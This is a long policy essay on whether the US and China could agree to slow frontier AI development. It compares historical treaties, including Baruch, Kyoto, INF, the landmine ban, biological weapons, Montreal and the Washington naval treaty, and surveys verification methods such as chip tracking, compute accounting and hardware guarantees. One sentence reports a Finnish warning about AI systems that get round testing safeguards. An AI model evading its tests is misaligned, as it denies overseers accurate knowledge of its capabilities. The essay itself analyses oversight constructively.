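Americans say they favour caution on AI when pollsters ask in general terms. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

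A poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, came closer to asking about competition with a rival. Time magazine reported in July 2024 that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording made the careful option more attractive by including a benefit of keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries.

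Neither question specified what China would do. A voter could choose caution while assuming that China would be cautious too, or that the United States had plenty of time. Pollsters could test this better by telling people that China has refused to slow down and that American precautions would cut a six-month lead to three, then asking whether to take them. Both polls were also taken before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have made people more willing to accept a smaller lead.

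How leaders talk about China may affect what each side would accept. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats. The letter argues that China can hardly negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". But the study concerned the public, as the letter admits, and political leaders may still bargain with people they have insulted. Trump and Xi agreed to their dialogue less than two weeks after Amodei's essay.

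Predictions about an agreement are mostly gloomy. The Express Tribune reported Bill Gates's view that a global framework for AI would be "more difficult" to create than the Cold War limits on nuclear weapons. Salib's prediction is narrower because it leaves room for a deal that lets China catch up or puts anyone who refuses at a disadvantage. None of these predictions includes a probability or a date, so their accuracy will be hard to judge later.

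Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed in September, predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Anthropic's six-week delay is a small counterexample. In January the company must decide whether its safety and security work has gone well enough to start training the next model, and Amodei has said it will wait longer if not.

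## What have powers done before when their rivals were not bound?

American officials want China to accept similar limits on AI, and they want the United States to stay ahead. Leading powers have faced much the same choice since the 1920s over battleships, atomic bombs, missiles, germ weapons and industrial chemicals. Sometimes they refused to accept limits while a rival was free to carry on, or left a treaty they had joined. At other times they accepted limits first, or agreed to unequal terms. Seven well-known cases can't show how often each response occurs, but they help explain which kinds of limit a leader will accept.

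### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and on June 14 it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium and thorium, and would license and inspect the rest. He called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of states that broke the rules, and said no great power should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect them (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

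The difficulty was the order of the steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working, and it would release its technical secrets in stages. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to surveys and inspectors and give up any independent route to a bomb. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs and would have learned much more about Soviet uranium.

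Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. In a telegram from Moscow, the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, reported that Gromyko wanted to ban making and using atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. The Soviet draft allowed three months to destroy them and left inspection for later. If this plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would have lost its bombs, though not the knowledge of how to make more. Each government wanted the other to be the first to take a step that would be hard to undo.

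The Soviet Union later made some concessions on inspection. In October one of its scientific advisers warned that the country seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspectors, according to archive documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. At the end of December the commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto stopped the proposals from going further, and a history by the U.S. Department of Energy calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

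Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The United States was also cautious because, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains, it saw Soviet troops as a threat to eastern Europe while its own conventional forces were rapidly demobilising. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over three years after Baruch's speech.

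Baruch had also made the plan harder to accept. An earlier American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history. States reached a compromise only after the American monopoly had ended. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation, recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that a 1947 Soviet proposal closely resembled the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the time states signed that treaty, five of them had the bomb, and the treaty let them keep it.

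*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. One of them, Boudreaux, concludes that a rival won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. China now makes a similar complaint about American plans for AI. Other researchers value the plan because it widened the range of ideas that governments could take seriously.

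AI differs in ways that make Baruch's sequence even harder to follow. The United States has a lead of months, not a monopoly, and could lose it before an international authority had hired its staff. Inspectors could watch a country dismantle a bomb, but a developer that deleted a model could keep a hidden copy. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed. Advanced chips are similarly concentrated, which makes them easier to control, but developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip.

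### Byrd-Hagel and the Kyoto Protocol

The US Senate once set almost the same conditions for a climate treaty that American officials now set for AI. In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on cuts in greenhouse gases, it voted 95–0 for a resolution containing those conditions, sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists the other five senators as not voting.

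The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposes any agreement that would commit rich countries to new emissions limits unless developing countries also accepted "new specific scheduled commitments" within the same compliance period. It separately opposes any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The first condition required developing countries to accept some dated commitment in the same period as the United States, but not an equal one. China could perhaps have met it by promising to slow the growth of its emissions. The second condition did not depend on what China did, so the Senate could have used it to reject even a treaty that bound every country.

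Negotiators in Kyoto met neither condition. The United States accepted a target of 7% below its 1990 emissions for 2008–2012, while 129 developing countries, including China and India, accepted no targets. President Bill Clinton had already pledged that the United States would not take on binding obligations "unless key developing nations meaningfully participate", as quoted in a Wisconsin Legislature resolution. His administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. It had said it would not do so until developing countries made commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*. George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

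The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* argues that Kyoto failed in the United States because it violated the resolution. That is true, but the paper doesn't separate the resolution's two conditions. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites estimates that Kyoto would have cost the United States about $325 billion and brought it about $12 billion in benefits. With costs so far above benefits, many senators would probably have voted against the treaty even if it had bound China too.

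By contrast, the European Union and Japan ratified the Kyoto Protocol although the two largest emitters, the United States and China, had no binding targets under it. Expert teams reviewed each country's emissions inventory, and a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but countries that stayed out faced no penalty. In 2011 Canada, which was far from meeting its target, announced that it was leaving and complained that the protocol covered neither the United States nor China.

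Before the conference, American negotiators had suggested "graduation requirements", under which developing countries would take on binding limits later, as they grew (U.S. Senate, *Senate Report 105-54*). A similar rule for AI could bind a rival's developers once their models reached a set capability. But climate change is a poor guide to how a leader in AI would react to its rival being bound later. If China burns more coal, the United States suffers some of the warming and may lose some factories, but China doesn't gain the means to dominate it. A rival that overtook the leader in AI during a few exempt years might gain those means.

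### The INF Treaty

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had more of them, so it eliminated 1,846 while the United States eliminated 846. China was not a party to the treaty and went on building such missiles.

The two sides checked each other closely. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019), each could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, monitor certain factories and observe the destruction of missiles. The right to inspect ended in May 2001, and both then relied largely on satellites and other intelligence.

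In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, later explained how Russia had disguised the violation. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 at long range from a fixed launcher, then at a shorter range from a mobile one. Each kind of test looked legal, but together they gave Russia a banned mobile missile. An AI treaty could create a similar loophole if it capped ordinary training runs but exempted, say, runs for safety research.

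Russia denied the charge. In January 2019 it offered to display the missile if the Americans would show that their missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused, partly because nobody can confirm a missile's range by looking at it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). In February the White House announced that the United States would suspend its obligations, and Trump said that it could not be the only country "unilaterally bound by this treaty, or any other". The United States withdrew from the treaty on August 2.

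Trump left the INF Treaty both because Russia had violated it and because China, which was not bound by it, had deployed thousands of the land-based missiles it banned. Better inspections or a penalty might have dealt with Russia's violation, but neither would have affected China. Russia had itself complained since the mid-2000s that its neighbours could have weapons it could not, so both parties objected that a third state had grown stronger outside the treaty. The same could happen to an AI treaty between the United States and China if a third country later produced a frontier developer.

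The United States kept its obligations under the INF Treaty for about five years after it first accused Russia of violating it. The U.S. Department of Defense said that its own missile programmes were still in their early stages because it had "scrupulously complied". The Congressional Research Service expected a new cruise missile to take about 18 months to deploy and new ballistic missiles at least five years. In the meantime, the United States could use missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty never banned. A leader that limited its best AI systems would have no obvious substitute, and it could not wait five years to respond if its lead were only a few months.

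Leaving the INF Treaty did not by itself restore a balance between the United States and Russia. Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until the United States did, but NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed one, the 9M729. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that the United States then sent a new launcher to the Philippines for exercises, and that Russia dropped its promise in August 2025 and began producing another missile, the Oreshnik. Leaving did free the United States to deploy missiles against China, which may have been its larger aim.

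### The landmine ban

Five of Russia's neighbours have recently left a treaty that Russia never joined. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. By 2025 it had 166 parties, but the United States, Russia and China had stayed out. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on December 27, 2025, according to the demining charity MAG, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland have since left too. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

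*Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb on withdrawal* gives two reasons for Finland's exit from the mine ban treaty. Finland has a long border with Russia, which is not a party, and "We have seen how Russia wages war today." Only the second reason was new, since Russia was already outside the treaty when Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed more than a million mines. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, from the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes the reversal mainly to changed assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the war in Ukraine, and also to political shifts in Finland and the United States. A country may accept an unequal obligation for years and then abandon it when a rival outside the treaty begins to look more dangerous.

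The military value of leaving the convention is disputed. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence calls the mines an effective and fairly cheap way to stop infantry. In a joint statement published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence, four defence ministers say their forces need "flexibility and freedom of choice". The Stimson Center, an American think tank, thinks the exits are highly unlikely to bring a significant military advantage and expects them to endanger civilians. The other parties could do little except express regret, since the convention sets no penalty for leaving or staying out. It relies mainly on members' own reports to check compliance.

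The convention doesn't let a country withdraw while it is at war, so Ukraine announced that it had suspended the treaty instead. The other parties replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension either. The United States had followed much of the ban for years without joining. It made no new mines and, apart from its transfers to Ukraine in 2024, didn't transfer them to other countries. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the main restrictions on their use with a memo. Because the American restraint was informal, one official could end it without giving notice to anyone.

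Finland now faces the same question about AI, this time as the country asking others to accept limits. The Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published in September, warns of systems that get round testing safeguards. On October 28 Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister discussed the idea with leaders from 29 countries. Nine days earlier a Finnish officer had said that the army was looking for suppliers of a million mines. Zaghloul (2026) argues in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* that Stubb's reason for leaving the landmine ban is also the hardest problem for the AI proposal. If Finland can't give up mines while Russia has them, the United States could give the same reason for not limiting its AI while China doesn't.

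One answer is that the United States is the stronger party in AI, while Finland is much weaker than Russia, so the United States has room for some restraint that Finland never had. But Finland can also reverse its decision to give up mines quite cheaply, whereas a country that fell two years behind in AI could not buy its way back so easily. Finland has set aside about €100 million for the mines, and *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that it plans to restart production at home. Its factories should be making them by 2028, roughly two years after it left the treaty banning them.

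### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The United States had a large programme, with stockpiles and a production plant in Arkansas. Nixon ordered the military to destroy the stocks and do only defensive research. A few months later he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

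When Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, his advisers thought they were of little use. The weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States could already use its nuclear arsenal to deter an attack. The advisers also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. This last concern applies to some AI research too. If a rival can copy or steal a dangerous capability soon after the leading developer creates it, that developer may be safer not creating it.

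The renunciation helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain had already proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union, which had wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time, agreed to this in 1971. States signed the convention in April 1972. The two superpowers accepted the same complete ban on developing, making and stockpiling the weapons, but nobody had the right to carry out inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

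Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union had set up a secret organisation, Biopreparat, which disguised weapons research as civilian pharmaceutical work. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

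Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later defected, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. A leader that restrains itself first can't reassure a rival that has no way to check. Even so, the United States suffered little from being deceived, because it had its nuclear deterrent and had not much wanted biological weapons. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because a leader overtaken by a rival that secretly broke a limit on AI would have no equally important weapon in reserve.

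### The aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol

In 1978 the United States, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), banned most aerosol sprays containing them because scientists had warned that these chemicals could damage the ozone layer. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps, but the European Community only froze its production capacity and cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30%. American companies could switch to other propellants or pump sprays at little cost, and many consumers had already stopped buying CFC sprays.

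The ban didn't solve the problem, because companies went on using CFCs in refrigerators, foam and electronics, and world production began to rise again in the 1980s. But it did lead American producers to support international limits in 1986, because they feared that Congress would regulate them further while their European competitors stayed free. DuPont, the largest producer, was also well placed to sell substitutes. A law that binds only the leading country's companies can therefore lead them to support a treaty. State laws on AI and Amodei's proposed speed limit might have a similar effect.

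In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay for ten years. Parties would stop buying CFCs, and later products that contained them, from countries outside the protocol, so countries that stayed out would lose markets. Despite this threat and the long grace period, China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs and promised more money if those two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member has since ratified the protocol, and the parties have almost eliminated CFCs.

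Each party reports its production and trade, but others can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 were rising when they should have been falling. Further work traced about half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again within a few years.

Sunstein also cites a US government estimate of what the protocol's cuts were worth to Americans, mostly in skin cancers avoided. The cuts would cost about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined, or about $1.4 trillion if the United States made them alone. By this estimate, the United States did not need other countries' consent to gain far more than it spent. Few people believe a country would gain similarly by slowing AI alone, because a rival that carried on could cause the same catastrophe.

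The protocol's incentives would also need to change for AI. A ten-year delay for developing countries did little harm because the ozone layer recovers slowly, but in AI a grace period of even ten months would be longer than most estimates of the American lead. And a trade restriction gives a country a reason to join only if joining ends the restriction. Amodei's plan to keep the chip controls after an agreement would remove that incentive.

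### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships. Britain had the largest navy, but the United States could afford to outbuild everyone. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by publicly offering to scrap 30 large American warships, built or under construction, if the others made similar cuts.

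The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each. With some exceptions, none of the five would start a new battleship for ten years, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

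Japan had wanted 70% of the American total but settled for 60%, partly because the United States could have built so many ships without a treaty that Japan's share would have fallen further. The Americans and the British also agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which would leave Japan stronger near home than the ratio implied. American negotiators knew that Tokyo would accept 60% if pressed, because their codebreakers were reading Japan's cables.

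The treaty had no inspectors. Battleships took years to build in yards that foreign attachés could watch, so governments thought they could manage without inspections. This worked fairly well for battleships. But the treaty limited the size of cruisers, not their number, and the powers began to compete in building cruisers. Some Japanese cruisers also exceeded the permitted tonnage.

Many Japanese naval officers considered the ratio a humiliation. Japan demanded equality in 1934, failed to get it and gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. It then secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, behind screens. Leaving turned out badly for Japan because it also freed the much richer United States to build, and in 1940 Congress voted to expand the American navy by about 70%.

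The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest precedent for a deal that preserves a leader's advantage, and it shows how hard such a deal would be to reach with China. Hughes based the ratio on the strength each navy already had. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so a ratio based on existing strength would give China roughly 14% of the American total, and Japan's officers resented being limited to 60%. Tonnage was also a fairly steady measure of a fleet's power, but developers can train a better model each year with the same number of chips, so fixing the ratio of computing power would not keep the ratio of capability steady for long.

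### Comparing the seven cases

The table compares the cases on what the leader gave up by accepting the limit, how much military value was at stake, whether others could detect cheating, and what a state lost by staying out. The landmine case had no leader among its parties, so the table instead shows what states such as Finland gave up.

| Case | Cost of the limit | Military value | Could others see cheating? | Cost of staying out | Result |
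|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | A monopoly | Very high | Only with wide access | None | No agreement |
| Kyoto Protocol | High, by the estimates Sunstein cites | None | Mostly | None | United States stayed out |
| INF Treaty | Moderate | High | Well until 2001, then less well | None for China | Lasted 31 years |
| Landmine ban | Low until the threat grew | Disputed | Poorly | Disapproval | Five states left |
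| Biological weapons | Low | Low, in American eyes | Hardly at all | None | Secret Soviet programme |
| CFCs | Low | None | Well | Lost trade | Near-total phase-out |
| Naval treaty | High | Very high | Well for battleships | An arms race against richer powers | Lasted 14 years |

The United States restricted CFC aerosols and renounced biological weapons before its rivals had promised to do the same, but it gave up little that it valued in either case. It made major military sacrifices only in the naval and INF treaties, where its rivals accepted limits at the same time and each party could see most of what the others were doing.

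Before both of those treaties, the rival had to compare a treaty with an arms race that had visibly begun. In 1921 the United States was in the middle of a huge naval building programme, and before the INF Treaty, NATO put new American missiles into Europe while it negotiated. Someone who wants the United States to slow down first could reasonably find this discouraging. But the missiles in Germany did not become more dangerous to their owner each month, as Amodei and Christiano fear self-improving AI systems would. A leader that used the same tactic with AI would be running the risk that the treaty was meant to reduce.

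Duties under an AI treaty would fall in different places in the table. Incident reports and better security would put little burden on the leader, as the aerosol ban did, so the United States could probably accept them first. A limit on capability would be more like the battleship limit, but harder to observe. Negotiators also have few models for checking such limits outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, and only two major ones covering other weapons.

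### Do states keep treaties because they are easy to keep?

States keep most of their treaties, and some scholars find this encouraging. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s that states usually break a treaty because its wording is vague or they lack the means to comply, and seldom because they have decided to cheat. On this view, treaties depend more on good administration than on punishment.

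The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that governments choose which treaties to make, and may choose ones that require little. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A state usually gains more by cheating on a deeper treaty while others comply, so the punishment has to be more severe to deter cheating. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties are shallow.

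Suppose, for example, that an AI treaty forbids training runs above 150 units of computing power when neither side's largest run exceeds 100. Both sides would comply until one wanted to exceed 150, and an observer who looked only at compliance would call the treaty a success.

A deep treaty needs much more support. In the earlier example, a state that cheated on an equal deal gained 22.5 points at a 30% risk of catastrophe. If the other parties had a 50% chance of catching that state, and it kept its gains even when caught, the penalty would have to exceed 45 points to deter it. The whole deal was worth only slightly more, at 47.5 points.

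Several historical cases support Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Russia met its Kyoto target easily because its economy had collapsed after 1990, the base year, and its emissions had fallen by about a third. Canada, which would have had to make real cuts, withdrew. Most parties to the landmine ban had no pressing need for mines, but five of those that came to believe they had one withdrew. The INF Treaty required large changes from both superpowers, and they accepted some of the most intrusive inspections that either had ever allowed.

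The ozone agreements show that a treaty that requires little can still be worth having. In 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that required them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. Two years later they agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. By then they had better science, cheaper substitutes and some practice in negotiating with each other. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could be a similar first step. But two years of faithful use by both governments would be weak evidence that either would keep to a much more burdensome speed limit.

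## How could each side check that the other complies?

The more a treaty demands, the more a party can gain by cheating. A treaty that slowed AI would therefore need strong verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is complying. Developers could report on their own compliance, but the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting doesn't replace outside oversight.

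*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the outside checks into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a declared model came from the training its developer described, and that it has the properties the treaty requires, such as a passing score on a safety test. They must also account for all the work done in known data centres, and make sure nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

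Some parts of AI development are much easier to observe than others. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and a data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide because it uses roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. A training run is less visible, because the building looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model to the public but not when it uses one for its own research, and the research itself may leave hardly any trace.

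### Counting chips and finding data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow the chips from the factory. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a search for huge buildings could miss part of a run.

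Each state would first declare its chips. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. They would use factory records to work out how many new chips to expect. Suppose the factories have made a million chips, inspectors find 970,000, and the owners can prove that they scrapped 10,000. The other 20,000 are missing, which is serious because Baker and colleagues count using a few thousand chips for several months as large-scale development.

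Governments could start such inspections immediately if they let the inspectors in. A less intrusive method is to have each chip report its own location. Servers in known places send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, so the method works only if nobody can extract the key.

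*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classifies this timing method as novel but not invasive. It suggests that the United States could test such tools while enforcing its export controls and later use them to verify a treaty. Engineers would then gain practical experience soon. But China regards the controls as coercion and might distrust a device that American officials first used to enforce them.

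Chip counts are least reliable for chips sold before tracking began, so governments would also need to look for data centres. Satellites can photograph construction and cooling equipment, infrared sensors can pick up waste heat, and electricity records may reveal a large new customer. A government can do much of this without the other side's consent. But other industries also use a lot of power, and a photograph can't show what a chip is computing. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

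### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who reaches the right building still needs special tools to check what the computers there are doing. Without such tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations.

One solution is to keep accounts of computing time. The operator records every job its chips run, inspectors verify as many entries as they can, and the parties check whether the unverified time would be enough for a violation. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If inspectors can verify 95% of them, about 1.1 million remain, which is too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million. But five such data centres together would have enough unverified time, and so would one data centre over five quarters. The parties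 would therefore have to add up unverified chip-hours across each country and over time.

Inspectors can verify an entry by running the same job again and comparing the results. They also need evidence that the operator didn't invent the entry later, and they have to get it without learning the operator's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash of all the data that passes through it, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The other government receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

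Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The operator supplies it to a secure facility, which repeats the computations and reports only whether everything matches. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks will catch at least one false record with 96% probability, however much data the centre handles. If it has misreported only one in ten thousand, the same number of checks will catch one only 27% of the time, and the inspectors would need ten times as many checks to reach 96%.

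Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design doesn't require either side to trust a chip the other made. But it monitors only what enters and leaves a known building, and guards or sensors have to make sure nothing leaves by another route. It can't detect computing in a building that nobody has declared.

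Running a job again is also harder than it sounds, because an AI model can give slightly different answers to the same question. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, describes a prototype that copes with this problem. It also covers several alternatives:

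- **Confidential computing.** Security features in some existing chips can certify which program or model is running. The user has to trust the chip's maker, and current versions offer little protection against a skilled attacker with physical access. They are also usually impractical for the largest models.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** These are mathematical proofs that a computation took place as described, and they reveal nothing else about it. Producing one has usually taken many orders of magnitude longer than the computation itself, though researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years.
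- **Power sensors.** The way a data centre's electricity use rises and falls gives a rough idea of the work it is doing. The readings are too coarse to reveal many secrets, but they also give inspectors less to go on.

Scher and Thiergart favour another approach, limiting the connections between groups of chips. Large training runs need chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers contain very little. If inspectors let 128 chips communicate freely with each other but allowed only a slow link to the outside, the group could serve customers but couldn't usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code.

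### Building the checks into the hardware

Engineers could also attach a small security processor to each AI chip and seal both in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. This design is called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The processor could confirm that the chip was doing only what its owner had declared. It could also enforce a rule, for example by blocking connections to more than an agreed number of other chips.

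The United States and China would both have to trust the processor. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider adapting existing designs, but note that companies develop commercial security chips quickly and to resist less dangerous opponents. The two sides could instead design a new processor together, justifying every choice to each other, or each could supply its own, with the chip working only when both processors agreed. A secret weakness in the American processor would then be useless without a matching one in the Chinese processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the extra cost from, say, 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

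Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. That is a useful deterrent but not a strong guarantee, so they also propose cameras, resident observers and separate testing laboratories.

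Old chips would lack the device. If the world's AI computing power doubled every nine months and every new chip had the device, old chips would provide about 6% of the total after three years. A treaty that also stopped the growth in computing power would leave old chips in the majority for longer, so engineers would have to retrofit them or inspectors would have to watch them in other ways.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one retrofittable version in less than two years. That time has now passed, and IFP found in August 2026 that no technology for verifying AI computing was mature. The work may still take less than two years once someone pays for it. IFP says that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification.

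### Evaluators, whistleblowers and spies

Methods that rely on people are closer to being usable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and a treaty could similarly put auditors inside AI companies. They could question staff, follow projects and notice when a company's explanations didn't fit its behaviour. Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators who do similar work, but it agreed to them voluntarily. China would want a say in choosing the auditors.

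AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors, interviews and AI-assisted reviews of company data would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to conduct unnoticed. This seems plausible for companies that have admitted inspectors, because a large run involves many people and leaves many records. The argument applies much less to a secret government project whose staff the inspectors have never met.

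Whistleblowers could reveal such a project. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests anonymous channels, financial rewards and asylum for an informant's family. The rewards could be modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

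Governments could set up such programmes quickly, but nobody can predict how well they would work. Baker and colleagues say their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Suppose each insider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in any quarter. A project with 500 insiders then has a 39% chance of exposure each quarter, while one with 50 has a 5% chance. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which had a huge staff, stayed largely hidden for far longer than these figures would suggest.

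Intelligence agencies already look for secret weapons programmes, and could also follow chip purchases, hiring and communications. Arms control treaties from the 1972 SALT I agreement to New START allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means, such as satellites, and forbade interference with that monitoring. An AI treaty could do the same. IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the verification if governments make an agreement before the technical tools are ready. But a government that discovers a violation may struggle to convince others, because publishing its evidence could expose a spy.

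### What the trials of 2026 cover

Two companies have begun testing verification tools on real hardware. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot system that records the network traffic of a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips and repeats some of the computations. It wants to prove, for example, that chips are running a finished model and not training a new one.

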